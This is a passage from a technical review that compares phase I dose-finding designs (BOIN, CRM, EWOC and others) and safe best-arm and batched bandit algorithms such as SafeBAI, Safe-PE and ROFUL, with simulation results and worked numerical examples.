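A longer trial doesn't necessarily give a precise estimate either. Wheeler and colleagues also describe a CRM trial of rViscumin, a drug for solid tumours, with a target risk of 0.20. Of the 37 patients treated, three had serious reactions under the final classification. The estimated risk at the chosen dose was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.44. The results also depended on judgement that no statistical rule can remove. During the trial, the safety committee reclassified an earlier reaction as not serious, which changed the fitted curve.

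### BOIN and the CRM in the original simulations

Liu and Yuan compared BOIN with the CRM in simulated trials of six doses and at most 36 patients, treated in groups of three, with a target risk of 0.25. They generated 10,000 random risk curves for each of three average gaps in risk between neighbouring doses near the target.

| Average distance | Design | Correct dose selected | Fewer than 6 patients at the MTD | More than 9 toxic reactions |
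|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | BOIN | 37.0% | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| 0.07 | CRM | 33.3% | 54.7% | 17.5% |
| 0.10 | BOIN | 46.2% | 28.7% | 14.8% |
| 0.10 | CRM | 44.7% | 43.0% | 16.9% |
| 0.15 | BOIN | 57.6% | 18.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.15 | CRM | 59.8% | 26.6% | 17.9% |

The two designs found the right dose about equally often. The distance between doses mattered much more than the choice of design, as the 1/gap² rule suggests. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (2016) reports the same pattern across a wider range of designs. Even with the widest spacing, each design chose a wrong dose in about four trials out of ten.

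The largest difference was in how often fewer than six patients in a trial received the MTD. The CRM gave the MTD to slightly more patients on average, but its results varied more from trial to trial. Liu and Yuan argue that this variation matters more to doctors than the average, because they run a trial only once.

The CRM did better than BOIN when its starting guess was right. With the MTD at dose 3, as the skeleton assumed, the CRM chose correctly in 61.1% of trials, compared with 53.0% for BOIN. With the MTD at dose 6, it chose correctly in 69.9%, compared with 82.4% for BOIN. Neither design was consistently safer. With the MTD at dose 3, BOIN gave an overly toxic dose to an average of 7.7 patients per trial and the CRM to 6.1. When the lowest dose was the MTD, the averages were 9.9 for BOIN and 10.8 for the CRM.

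These results don't isolate the effect of elimination, because Liu and Yuan added their elimination rule to every design except the CRM, which had its own safety rule. They also tested only one skeleton, which a research team would normally adjust to its own trial.

### The price of avoiding overdoses

Yuan and colleagues compared BOIN with the 3+3 design in trials of five doses and 30 patients. They simulated 10,000 trials for each of 16 risk curves at each target. With a target of 0.25, BOIN chose the correct dose in 12 to 16 percentage points more trials on most curves. But the 3+3 design generally had the lowest risk of giving most patients an overly toxic dose when the target was 0.25 or 0.30, because it kept many patients on doses that were too low.

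They also tested mTPI, another design that uses only data from the current dose. It splits the possible toxicity risks into three ranges (too low, acceptable and too high), divides each range's posterior probability by its length, and bases the dose decision on the range with the highest result. Suppose the acceptable range is 0.17 to 0.23, with a probability of 0.09, and the range above it has a probability of 0.90. The results are 0.09/0.06 = 1.5 and 0.90/0.77 = 1.17, so mTPI keeps the dose despite a 90% chance that it is too toxic. In most of the simulated cases, BOIN was less than half as likely as mTPI to give at least 80% of patients an overly toxic dose.

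*Accuracy, safety, and reliability of novel Phase I trial designs* (Zhou, Yuan and Nie, 2018) is the broadest of these comparisons. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, it simulated 2,000 trials on each of 1,000 random risk curves, with six doses, at most 36 patients per trial and a target risk of 0.25. BOIN and the CRM again chose the correct dose about equally often, 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the 3+3 design. These two designs also gave similar shares of patients a dose with a risk of 0.33 or more.

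Two designs with overdose control, EWOC and the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM), gave fewer patients such a dose. But BLRM chose the correct dose 5 to 10 percentage points less often than even the 3+3 design, and EWOC chose it about as often as 3+3 did. Both were also more likely to treat fewer than six patients at the MTD. A pessimistic test protects patients in the trial but can leave later patients with a worse dose.

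*A hybrid design for dose-finding oncology clinical trials* (2022) found a similar problem in 15 scenarios. BLRM did especially badly when the lowest dose was the MTD, possibly because its overdose rule often stopped the trial early. In the same comparison, the CRM chose the correct dose more often than the other designs when the target was 0.20, but BOIN was competitive at higher targets. No design was best across all these studies, and the ranking depends on the target, the risk curves and the settings of each design. Yuan helped invent BOIN and took part in three of the comparisons, but the Gao team's review was similarly restrained. It concluded that BOIN "generally performed well", which doesn't mean that other designs did badly.

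### FDA guidance and newer designs

The FDA's *Determination Letter* of December 2021 accepted BOIN as fit for purpose in phase I trials to find the MTD. The letter covers the version with three equally likely rates, described above, and doesn't rule out other designs. During the review, the FDA's statisticians found errors in the published derivation. The corrected design lowers the dose only if the observed rate exceeds the upper boundary, while the original also lowered it if the two were equal. The correction didn't affect the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, because no observed rate in them could equal the boundary.

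The letter warns that BOIN may estimate risk poorly for drug combinations, where toxicity may not rise steadily with dose, and for drugs whose side effects appear late. The basic design needs one group's results before choosing the next group's dose. If it counted patients as safe before their side effects had time to appear, it could raise the dose too soon.

*BE-BOIN* (2026) extends the design to late side effects and to *backfilling*, which places extra patients on lower doses that the trial has already tested. In simulations, its first stage chose the correct MTD in 55.4% of trials on average, compared with 52.0% for a CRM with similar extensions. The CRM version also gave an overly toxic dose to 3.9 more patients per trial on average. In two scenarios, it gave such doses to 16.5 and 19.4 patients, compared with 9.7 and 13.8 for BE-BOIN. The CRM version tended to raise the dose quickly,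 which led to this overdosing but helped when the highest dose was the MTD. In that case it was correct in 86.9% of trials, compared with 67.9% for BE-BOIN. Sample sizes were similar, at about 76 patients for both designs in the first scenario.

A trial can also combine local rules with a fitted curve. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model-Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (2025) uses simple rules such as BOIN's to choose doses during the trial, then fits a dose–response model to select the final dose. An error in the curve can therefore affect the final choice but can't expose patients in the trial to a toxic dose.

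Finding the MTD may also no longer be enough. According to Precision for Medicine, a company that runs clinical trials, the FDA now expects developers to compare several doses in randomised studies and to consider efficacy and long-term side effects as well as early toxicity. A drug's benefit may stop rising at doses well below the MTD, and a design that measures only toxicity can't detect this.

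## Elimination and model-based exploration on the same simulated drug trials

Phase I designs look for the right dose of a single drug, while *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* studies the choice between several drugs with adjustable doses. Each drug is an arm, and the best drug is the one with the greatest average effect at its highest safe dose. The algorithm starts with a known safe dose of each drug and may give a higher dose only after certifying that it is safe. It has to name the best drug with probability at least 1 − δ, but it doesn't have to find that drug's highest safe dose exactly. The paper compares its algorithms, which drop arms, with SafeOpt, which doesn't, on the same simulated problems.

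### SafeBAI-Linear step by step

The first algorithm, SafeBAI-Linear, assumes that effect and risk are both proportional to dose. A drug given at dose a has an average effect of ra and average risk of sa. The slopes r and s are unknown and differ from drug to drug. The highest safe dose is α/s, so the drug's best safe effect is αr/s, unless the highest available dose is lower than α/s.

The algorithm works in phases and halves its tolerance ε each time, starting from 1/2. In each phase it takes every remaining drug in turn. If a is the highest dose of the drug certified so far, the steps are:

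1. It gives dose a to N patients, where N is 2σ² ln(8dℓ²/δ)/ε², rounded up. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of drugs and ℓ is the number of the phase.
2. It divides the average effect and average risk by a to get the estimates r̂ and ŝ. With high probability, both are within ε/a of the true slopes.
3. It certifies a new dose, α/(ŝ + ε/a). It also computes α/(ŝ − ε/a), a dose at or above the safety limit.
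4. It multiplies the certified dose by r̂ − ε/a to get a lower bound on the drug's best safe effect. It multiplies the other dose by r̂ + ε/a to get an upper bound.

At the end of the phase, the algorithm drops every drug whose upper bound is below another drug's lower bound. It stops when only one drug is left. If ŝ is no larger than ε/a, the data provide no upper limit on the safe dose, so the algorithm has to use the highest available dose in step 4. The published pseudocode leaves out this case.

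The proof that the new dose is safe is short. If ŝ is within ε/a of s, then ŝ + ε/a is at least s, so the average risk at the new dose is

s · α/(ŝ + ε/a) ≤ s · α/s = α.

The choice of N keeps the total probability of an inaccurate estimate, over all drugs and phases, below δ. The proof requires proportionality but no data from the new dose.

The new dose is higher than the current one only if ε is smaller than α − ŝa, the current dose's estimated margin below the threshold. A starting dose close to the limit therefore delays the first increase. Once the dose rises, the estimates improve faster, because doubling the dose halves the error in both slopes.

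### An example with five drugs

In the paper's first test, the risk threshold is 1 (risk here is a score, not a probability), the starting dose is 0.1 and the highest available dose is 1.5. Drug 1 has r = 1 and s = 1, drug 2 has r = 0.9 and s = 1.5, and every other drug has r = 1 and s = 5. If there are five drugs and all observed averages equal the true ones, the certified dose of drug 1 rises from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.40, 0.76 and 0.92 over four phases, towards its true limit of 1. The table shows the bounds on each drug's best safe effect.

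| Drug | True best safe effect | Bounds after phase 3 | Bounds after phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 to 1.91 | 0.85 to 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.27 to 1.16 | 0.48 to 0.74 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.48 | already dropped |

After phase 3, the best safe effect of drugs 3 to 5 is at most 0.48, while that of drug 1 is at least 0.52, so the algorithm drops all three. It drops drug 2 after phase 4. With σ² = 0.5, as in the paper's test, and δ = 0.05, the first three phases together take 726 patients per drug and the fourth takes 2,422, for a total of 8,474 patients. Keeping drugs 3 to 5 for the fourth phase would have added 7,266.

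### The cost of locating the safety limit

A losing drug could turn out to be the best in two ways. Its effect per unit of dose could be greater than it seems, or its risk per unit could be lower, so that patients could safely take more of it. An algorithm has to rule out both. For noise with variance one and no upper limit on the available doses, the paper proves that any algorithm with error rate δ needs an average of at least

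(2/3) ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ (1 + (r*/s*)² + (r/s)²) / Δ²

trials. The sum runs over the losing drugs, Δ is the difference between the best drug's best safe effect and the losing drug's, and r* and s* are the best drug's slopes. The part 1/Δ² is the usual cost of comparing two effects. The rest is the extra cost of locating the safety limit. In the five-drug example the sum is 24.3, of which the comparison of effects accounts for 10.9 and the safety limit for 13.4.

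This lower bound applies even to an algorithm that may use every safe dose from the first trial. SafeBAI-Linear has to certify its doses gradually, but when the highest available dose of every drug is unsafe, the main term of its upper bound matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. Gradual certification adds only terms that don't depend on Δ. If a drug's highest available dose is safe, the upper bound has a further term for confirming this, which grows with the inverse square of that dose's safety gap.

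The constants and smaller terms can still be large. One term is proportional to 1/α⁸, which is about 15,000 per drug for a threshold of 0.30. In the five-drug example, with noise variance 0.5, the lower bound is only about 17 trials, compared with 8,474 in the calculation above. The same problems are hard under both bounds, but neither bound helps in deciding how many patients to recruit.

### Why the general version has to cross the limit

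SafeBAI-Monotonic replaces proportionality with a weaker assumption. Effect never falls as the dose rises, and risk always rises, but by at most 1 per unit of dose. If the observed risk at dose a is ν̂, with an error of at most ε, the algorithm certifies the dose

a + α − ν̂ − ε.

This is SafeOpt's certification rule with a slope limit of 1. The algorithm repeats the step until the estimated margin is at most 2ε, and only then halves ε. While the margin is much larger than the error, a more precise estimate would hardly lengthen the step.

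Under this weaker assumption, safe doses alone can't rule out a drug. Suppose the risk threshold is 0.30, one drug's highest certified dose has an effect of 0.20 and a risk of 0.28, and another drug has a proven safe effect of 0.50. The slope limit sets a maximum rate at which the first drug's risk can rise but no minimum, so a much higher dose could also be safe and have an effect of 0.90. Data from a dose with a risk of at least 0.30 would settle whether the first drug can be ruled out, because every safe dose is lower than that one and can't be more effective.

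The algorithm may therefore use doses with a risk of up to α + ε_safe, where the user chooses the allowance ε_safe. It raises the dose until the data show a risk of at least α. It then searches for a lower dose that still has a risk of at least α, which gives a tighter upper bound on the drug's best safe effect.

According to the paper's theorem, the algorithm makes only safe trials, where "safe" means a risk of at most α + ε_safe. Some of these trials deliberately exceed the threshold α by a small amount. A hospital could lower the threshold by ε_safe to keep every dose within its real limit, but the algorithm would then compare the drugs at lower doses, where a different one might be best. A smaller ε_safe also raises the bound on the number of trials, because part of the bound grows as 1/ε_safe².

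### Tests against SafeOpt and Safe-LTS

The linear test also includes Safe-LTS, an algorithm designed for linear models with direct measurements of risk (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019, *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*). In each round, Safe-LTS adds random noise to the estimated reward weights. Among the actions that pass a pessimistic safety test, it then plays the one that looks best under the noisy weights.

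The pessimistic test may exclude the best action, so the random errors must be larger than in ordinary Thompson sampling by a factor of 1 + 2LS/C, where C is the threshold and L and S are upper bounds on the lengths of the action and weight vectors. For the five drugs above, this factor would be about 28, because the steep risk slopes make S large. With d features, the regret of Safe-LTS grows as d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate that Moradipari and colleagues cite for linear Thompson sampling without a safety limit.

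The linear test had 5, 10 or 20 drugs, with results averaged over 10 runs. SafeBAI-Linear needed far fewer trials than SafeOpt or Safe-LTS. With 10 drugs, it was also the quickest to find a drug and a certified dose with nearly the best possible effect.

The second test used logistic curves, which are common in dose-finding research. At input a, a drug's effect is 1/(1 + e^(−ra)) and its risk is 1/(1 + e^(−sa)). The test set the threshold at 0.30, used 3, 5, 10 or 20 drugs, and averaged results over 20 runs. SafeBAI-Monotonic needed about half as many trials as SafeOpt in every case. SafeOpt also became slow to compute beyond about 5,000 trials. In both tests, every algorithm found the best drug in every run, and the paper reports no unsafe trials.

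The logistic "doses" are inputs to a formula rather than amounts of a drug. They run from −3 to −0.5, and the safety limit is −0.85. The best drug has r = 0.01, the others have r = 10, and all have s = 1. Over the safe range, the best drug's effect rises only from 0.493 to 0.498, and the effect of the others stays below 0.001. The best drug is therefore far ahead at the starting dose, and raising the dose barely changes its lead. The test can't show how well the algorithm handles a drug that is weak at low doses but best at higher ones, or drugs that differ in toxicity.

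The paper reports no unsafe trials, but if the test followed the published algorithm, some doses must have been slightly above the safety threshold, because SafeBAI-Monotonic can't drop a drug until it has found a dose with a risk of at least 0.30. The paper doesn't state how far above the threshold doses were allowed to go, but the highest input, −0.5, has a risk of 0.38. SafeOpt never deliberately crosses the threshold, so the two algorithms were probably not working under the same restriction.

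### Where the saving comes from

SafeBAI and SafeOpt both use a pessimistic test and predict the risk of untried doses from other doses, so these simulations don't compare elimination for risk with a safety model. The main difference is that SafeBAI drops whole drugs for low reward, while SafeOpt can keep trying a losing drug as long as the results might certify more doses. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* suggests that SafeOpt and Safe-LTS were slower because they used trials to find the highest safe doses of losing drugs. The five-drug calculation supports this explanation, since dropping drugs 3 to 5 early avoids 46% of the trials that four full phases would take.

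The set-up also accounts for part of the difference. SafeOpt has no rule for stopping with a guaranteed answer, so the researchers added one. They gave SafeOpt 50 evenly spaced doses per drug and let it stop only once it had found all the safe doses that could be optimal and one drug's lower bound on reward was above every other drug's upper bound. The first condition requires more than identifying the best drug.

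Safe-LTS received a stopping rule similar to SafeBAI-Linear's, but it was designed to keep regret low, not to identify the best drug. Its theory also assumes that the actions form a convex set, and a set of separate drugs is not convex.

For the logistic test, the researchers fixed SafeOpt's confidence multiplier at 3 and simplified SafeBAI-Monotonic's formula for the number of patients. With these changes, neither algorithm's guarantee applies. The researchers left out StageOpt because they expected it to have the same weaknesses as SafeOpt. GoOSE would have been a stronger competitor, since it expands the certified set only where doing so could improve the reward.

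The tests are good evidence that an algorithm should stop exploring a drug once it can't be the best, but weak evidence of how much this would save in a real trial, where the drugs may be much closer in effect and a dose above the limit may be unacceptable.

### The price of forced safe exploration

SafeBAI-Linear treats each drug separately. Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, study arms that share the same unknown weights, so that trials of one arm also give information about others. Their algorithm, Safe-LinGapE, can play an arm at partial strength, which scales down both its reward and its risk. It knows a low strength that is safe for every arm, and it works in two stages:

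1. It plays random arms at the low strength for a fixed number of trials, then certifies a higher strength for each arm with a pessimistic test.
2. It plays arms at their certified strengths and chooses those that best separate the leading arm from its closest rival. It stops once the possible difference is small enough.

The first stage limits how good the final choice can be. If the certified strength of the best arm is only 80% of its true safe maximum, the final choice can fall short by up to 20% of that arm's reward, in addition to the tolerance ε. To reduce the total shortfall to ε, the first stage has to grow roughly as 1/ε². This increase is larger than in SafeBAI-Linear's bound, where gradual certification adds only terms that don't depend on the gaps. Shang and colleagues report that updating the certified strengths during the second stage avoids the problem in practice, but their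 proof doesn't cover this version.

Safe-LinGapE was compared with LinGapE, the same method without a safety limit, on a problem with four arms. The first arm has a reward of 2, and the fourth is almost identical, with a reward of 1.99. The two differ mainly in their second feature. Pulling the second arm measures that feature directly, so it is the most informative arm, although its reward is zero. Its risk at full strength is 1, twice the safety limit of 0.5.

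| Algorithm | Average number of trials | Unsafe trials |
|---|---|---|
| LinGapE | 1,915 | 93.5% |
| Safe-LinGapE | 4,254 | 0% |

The results are averages over 10 runs. Both algorithms began with 800 forced trials spread evenly over the arms, so the percentage of unsafe trials must refer to the later ones. The safety constraint made the search about 2.2 times as long. The safe version could play the second arm at no more than half strength, and a trial at half strength gives only a quarter of the information because the noise stays the same. The limit slows the search here even though it excludes no arm with a high reward.

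The problem is adapted from a standard hard case, so the factor of 2.2 is not typical of safe exploration. If the most informative arms were all safe at full strength, the safe version would lose much less.

### When the whole limit matters

A hospital may also want to know the highest safe dose for each type of patient. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) addresses this problem with an algorithm called M-SafeUCB, which assumes that toxicity never falls as the dose rises and that a dose of zero is safe for everyone. For each type of patient, the algorithm finds the highest dose at which the upper confidence bound on toxicity equals the threshold. It then picks the type whose prediction at that dose is most uncertain and gives that dose.

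Unlike SafeOpt, M-SafeUCB can reach every safe dose and doesn't need to track potential expanders, because it can start again from zero for each type of patient. Its guarantee still needs a known bound on the function's RKHS norm. Losalka and Scarlett tested it alongside an adapted version of SafeOpt and other methods, on problems that included a simulated clinical trial. They report that its performance agreed with the theory.

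M-SafeUCB uses one function for both toxicity and benefit, following the usual phase I assumption that the two rise together. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (2024) models them separately and does not assume that benefit rises with toxicity. For drug combinations, it only requires that toxicity rise with the dose of one of the drugs.

Dropping arms would not help with this task, because every type of patient needs a dose. The hospital needs SafeOpt's detailed mapping of safe ranges, even though that mapping slows the search when the goal is to find the one best drug.

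## Exploring safely in a few large phases

If side effects take six weeks to appear, a hospital that waited for each patient's result before treating the next would need about 115 years to treat 1,000 patients. If it treated them in ten phases, with everyone in a phase treated at once, it would need 60 weeks. Websites have a different reason to work in phases. Zhu and Kveton (2021) point out in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* that updating an experiment in near real time puts heavy demands on a company's computer systems.

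The number of trials doesn't show this difference, so *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (Tuynman and Degenne, 2025) counts phases and trials separately. In its model, the algorithm sees no results until a phase ends, so it can't change the plan or stop partway through. If the plan includes an unsafe arm, every patient assigned to that arm receives it, even if the first few react badly. A pessimistic safety test is especially useful here because it certifies an arm before the phase begins.

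### Halving the tolerance

Phased elimination usually compares arms by reward alone. With a risk threshold α, it can work as follows, starting from a tolerance ε of 1/2:

1. The algorithm tries every surviving arm ln(2/δ′)/(2ε²) times, rounded up. By Hoeffding's inequality, each observed average is then within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ′.
2. It drops every arm whose observed risk is more than ε above α.
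3. It drops every arm whose observed reward is more than 2ε below that of an arm it has shown to be safe.
4. It halves ε and repeats the steps with new data.

If all the estimates are accurate, the best safe arm always survives, and an unsafe arm with safety gap Γ is eliminated no later than the first phase in which 2ε is smaller than Γ. Since ε is 1/2ᵐ in phase m, this is the first phase after log₂(2/Γ), which is phase 5 for a gap of 0.10 and phase 6 for a gap of 0.05. Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials but adds only one phase.

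The total number of trials, T, also limits the number of phases. Each phase tries a surviving arm four times as often as the previous phase did, so there can be at most about ½ log₂(2T/ln(2/δ′)) phases.

The table applies these steps to the four doses, assuming the observed averages equal the true ones. It uses δ′ = 0.05/80, which covers the reward and risk of four doses over ten phases.

| Phase | Tolerance | Patients per dose | Doses tried | Dropped afterwards |
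|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 17 | all four | none |
| 2 | 0.25 | 65 | all four | 120 mg, for its risk |
| 3 | 0.125 | 259 | 20, 40 and 80 mg | none |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1,034 | 20, 40 and 80 mg | 80 mg for its risk, 20 mg for its reward |

The trial enrolls 4,207 patients in four phases over 24 weeks. Of these, 1,375 receive the unsafe 80 mg dose, most of them in the last phase. With an error allowance for up to 3,000 checks per dose, an algorithm that checked after every patient would drop 80 mg after about 690 patients had received it.

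Working in phases requires extra trials. The tolerance falls in large steps, so the last phase can be up to four times as long as necessary, and discarding the earlier data increases the total by up to a third. An arm therefore gets at most about five times as many trials as it would if the algorithm could stop at exactly the right tolerance.

### How Safe-PE extends the safe distance

*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) combines phases with a pessimistic safety test. Its algorithm, Safe Phased Elimination (Safe-PE), uses the linear model described earlier, with unknown weights for reward and risk. It chooses one of k *directions* and how far to follow it, up to a maximum distance. A direction could be one drug or a fixed combination of drugs, and the distance would be the dose.

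Reward is proportional to distance, so the best action always goes as far as is safe or available in its direction. The algorithm has to learn which direction is best and how far it can safely go. It needs a number S that is at least as large as the length of either weight vector. Every distance up to α/S is then safe from the start. Phase j lasts for 2^(j−1) rounds and has these steps:

1. In each round, the algorithm considers the farthest certified point in every surviving direction and plays the one with the widest confidence interval.
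2. It estimates the reward and risk weights from this phase's data.
3. It drops directions whose estimated reward is too low.
4. It extends each surviving direction to the farthest point whose highest plausible risk is within α. The certified distance never shrinks.

The width of an interval depends on which actions the algorithm has played but not on their results, so the algorithm can plan each phase in advance. Each phase is twice as long as the one before, so J phases last 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(J−1) = 2^J − 1 rounds. T rounds therefore need log₂(T + 1) phases, rounded up, which is 10 phases for 1,000 rounds and 14 for 10,000.

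Safe-PE eliminates directions only for low reward, never for risk, because a short enough distance along any direction is always safe. SafeBAI-Linear also eliminates only for low reward, but the directions in Safe-PE share the same unknown weights.

### Why the elimination test is looser

Comparing rewards at the certified points can mislead, because the best direction may not yet have reached its safe limit. Suppose α is 0.30 and S is 2, so that two drugs each start with a certified dose of 0.15 units.

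| Drug | Effect per unit | Risk per unit | Highest safe dose available | Effect at that dose | Effect at 0.15 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

After a phase with accurate averages and a possible error of 0.04 in each, an ordinary test would drop drug A because its effect is 0.09 lower than drug B's, more than the combined error of 0.08. But drug A is better at its safe limit. Based on the same data, its risk at 0.15 units is at most 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. The algorithm can therefore raise the dose by a factor of 0.30/0.13, to about 0.35 units, where drug A already beats drug B.

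Safe-PE avoids this mistake with an extra allowance. When it last extended a direction, the highest plausible risk at the new point was α. If the possible error there was w′, the true risk is at least α − 2w′, and the point is at least a fraction 1 − 2w′/α of the way to the safe limit. The missing distance can hide a reward of at most 2Sw′/α. The algorithm therefore keeps a direction as long as its estimated reward is lower than that of the leading certified point by no more than

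w₁ + w₂ + 2Sw′/α,

where w₁ and w₂ are the possible errors in the two rewards.

In the example, 2S/α is 13.3, so even an error of 0.04 adds 0.53 to the allowance, and drug A stays. But inferior drugs also stay longer. With equal errors, the total allowance is 15.3 times the error, compared with 2 times under the ordinary test. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so dropping an inferior drug can take almost 60 times as many trials.

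### Safe-PE and ROFUL

The same paper introduces ROFUL, which updates after every round. It follows the earlier rule of moving from a safe action, here zero, towards an optimistic candidate. The candidate is the action with the highest plausible reward among those that pass an optimistic safety test. Both algorithms keep every round safe with high probability.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret bound grows as √(dT)/α² for Safe-PE and as d√T/α for ROFUL, where d is the number of features. Safe-PE's bound depends less on d because the algorithm fixes each phase's actions before that phase's results are available. This allows an ordinary confidence interval for each direction, and the interval at one distance also covers every other distance in that direction. ROFUL's choices depend on earlier noise, so it needs an ellipsoid that covers all directions at once. With unit-scale noise, ten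 directions, ten features, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the main part of the confidence-width multiplier is about 4.3 for Safe-PE and 11.4 for ROFUL.

Safe-PE's advantage over ROFUL requires independent noise and a limited number of directions. If the directions are the 2^d corners of a hypercube, Safe-PE's bound also grows as d√T. ROFUL works with infinitely many directions and allows noise that depends on the past, as long as its average stays zero.

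Hutchinson and colleagues compared the two algorithms in three simulated runs with ten directions. Only one direction had any reward, and the threshold was 0.5. ROFUL had clearly lower regret, although the growth rates above favour Safe-PE for these values. They note that algorithms based on upper confidence bounds often beat elimination in practice despite weaker regret bounds.

The constants in their theorems make the result less surprising. With S = 2, as in the simulation, the factor in front of the width multiplier is 1,970 in Safe-PE's bound and 12 in ROFUL's. Safe-PE's narrower intervals offset only a small part of this difference. The loose elimination test probably also contributes, since it makes Safe-PE spend many rounds on directions with no reward.

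The simulation gave ROFUL each result immediately, so it doesn't show which algorithm would do better with late results. A hospital that gets its results only at the end of a phase couldn't run ROFUL as designed.

A variant of ROFUL also uses elimination, provided the best direction beats all others by a known reward gap. It runs ROFUL until it has played one direction often enough to prove that this direction is the best, then drops the rest and learns only how far to go in that direction. From then on, the regret no longer depends on the number of features. The simulation of this variant used a looser threshold of 0.9 and a lower S of 1.5, because the first stage would otherwise have lasted the whole run.

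### SafePE and its sampling plans

The SafePE algorithm of Zhu and Kveton has almost the same name but defines safety differently. It compares new arms with a default action whose average reward is known. At every point in the run, the expected total reward so far must be at least a chosen fraction of what the default would have earned. Safe rounds can therefore offset unsafe ones. The constraint also doesn't limit the risk of any individual arm, so a drug that works well but is toxic would satisfy it.

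In each phase, SafePE chooses a sampling plan that gives the least-tried new option as large a share of the trials as possible. The plan has to meet the reward requirement even if every new option is only as good as its lower confidence bound.

Suppose a website has a default page with an average reward of 0.50 and four new designs, and it must keep 90% of the default's reward, or 0.45. Without any data, all lower bounds are zero. The default then gets 90% of visitors, and each new design gets 2.5%. If the lower bounds later rise to 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, each design can get 5%, because

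0.80 × 0.50 + 0.05 × (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.40) = 0.45.

With the larger share, collecting the same amount of data on each design takes half as many visitors. Once every surviving design has a lower bound of at least 0.45, the default's share falls to zero, although SafePE never explicitly drops the default.

Within each phase, SafePE runs the default first to build a surplus in the total before the new designs start. After running them, it drops every design whose observed reward is at least 2ε below the best, then halves ε. T rounds take at most log₂(2T) phases. With four designs and 10,000 visitors, there are at most 14 phases and about 70 switches between pages.

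The regret bound is about √(KT) + K/((1 − c)r), apart from logarithmic factors, where K is the number of new options, c is the required share and r is the default's reward. Raising c from 90% to 99% makes the second term ten times as large. Zhu and Kveton tested single-phase plans in three experiments with linear models, but did not test SafePE itself in them.

### Fewer phases, more trials

Phases can grow much faster than by doubling. One standard schedule ends them after T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) rounds and so on, where T is the total number of rounds. If T is a million, the first three phases end at about 1,000, 31,600 and 178,000 rounds. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (Ren, Jin and Xu, 2024) shows that a number of phases proportional to ln ln T is enough for the best worst-case regret in a linear model. Its algorithm needs up to about ln T phases to achieve much lower regret on problems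 with a clear reward gap. Earlier lower bounds show that both numbers of phases are close to the minimum.

These results don't include safety limits. Very long phases would be risky under an optimistic safety test, because an unsafe arm that survived the first 1,000 rounds could stay in the plan for the next 30,600.

Tuynman and Degenne prove a lower bound for algorithms that have to give a correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ. Let H be the difficulty of the problem, so that the best possible number of trials is about H ln(1/δ). Suppose an algorithm uses at most γ times that many on every problem with a difficulty between H₀ and some upper limit. For small δ and problems in that range, the number of phases it needs is at least of the order of

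ln(H/H₀) / [ ln ln(H/H₀) + ln( γK ln(1/δ) · (largest gap/smallest gap)² ) ].

The proof uses a chain of problems with smaller and smaller gaps. An algorithm that is efficient on the easiest problem has to keep its first phase short. But a short phase can't reliably distinguish that problem from a slightly harder one, so the algorithm needs another phase. The same argument applies further along the chain.

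The extra trials, γ, appear only inside a logarithm, so a small reduction in phases can require many more trials. But the bound is weak for easy problems such as the four doses. With noise variance 0.25, H₀ = 1 and δ = 0.05, it gives less than one phase, and it becomes informative only when the gaps are far smaller.

The same paper's algorithm, PET, explores all arms equally until it can estimate the difficulty, then plans a final phase to determine the answer. On average, it uses at most log₂(H/H₀) phases plus a constant. Halving every gap therefore adds about two phases to this limit, while the number of trials at least quadruples.

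The lower bound covers tasks such as sorting arms into those above and below a threshold, which is the same as deciding which arms are unsafe. The theorem applies to algorithms that can try any arm. Forbidding some trials can't make this task easier, so the bound also holds for algorithms that stay within a safety limit, unless they have extra information such as a model of risk. The theorem doesn't cover finding the best safe arm, which depends on both reward and risk.

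A safety limit can also make several phases necessary, however many trials each one contains. Suppose the slope limit is 0.015 per milligram, as before, the true slope is 0.005, and the safe starting dose is 20 mg. Even if the hospital knows the exact risk at every certified dose, each phase closes only a third of the remaining distance to the true limit of 60 mg. The highest certified dose rises to 33, 42 and 48 mg over the first three phases, and getting within 1 mg of the limit takes ten. If the hospital could assume that risk is proportional to dose, a single large phase at 20 mg would be enough to certify doses close to 60 mg.

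### When results arrive late

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly studied late results and safety limits separately. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) shows that an algorithm with few phases performs worse when it doesn't know how hard the problem is, because it has to plan its phases without that knowledge. With immediate feedback, algorithms for the same kind of problem can adapt to the unknown difficulty without performing worse.

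*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) adapts phased elimination to patients who arrive continuously. In each phase, the algorithm keeps assigning arms according to a plan until every arm in it has enough results. An arm with a very small share of the patients would hold up the whole phase, so the paper adjusts the plan to give each of its arms a minimum share.

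If delays don't depend on the results, they increase the regret by only about the longest average delay of any arm. An earlier bound multiplied the delay by d^(3/2), where d is the number of features. For ten features and a delay of 60 patients, this reduces the added term from about 1,900 to 60, ignoring constants. If delays do depend on the results, a factor of √d is unavoidable, which makes the term about 190. Drug trials may well fall in this harder case, because researchers can see a side effect when it occurs but can be certain of its absence only after the full observation period. The algorithm has no safety limit, so it could give many patients an unsafe arm before their results arrive.

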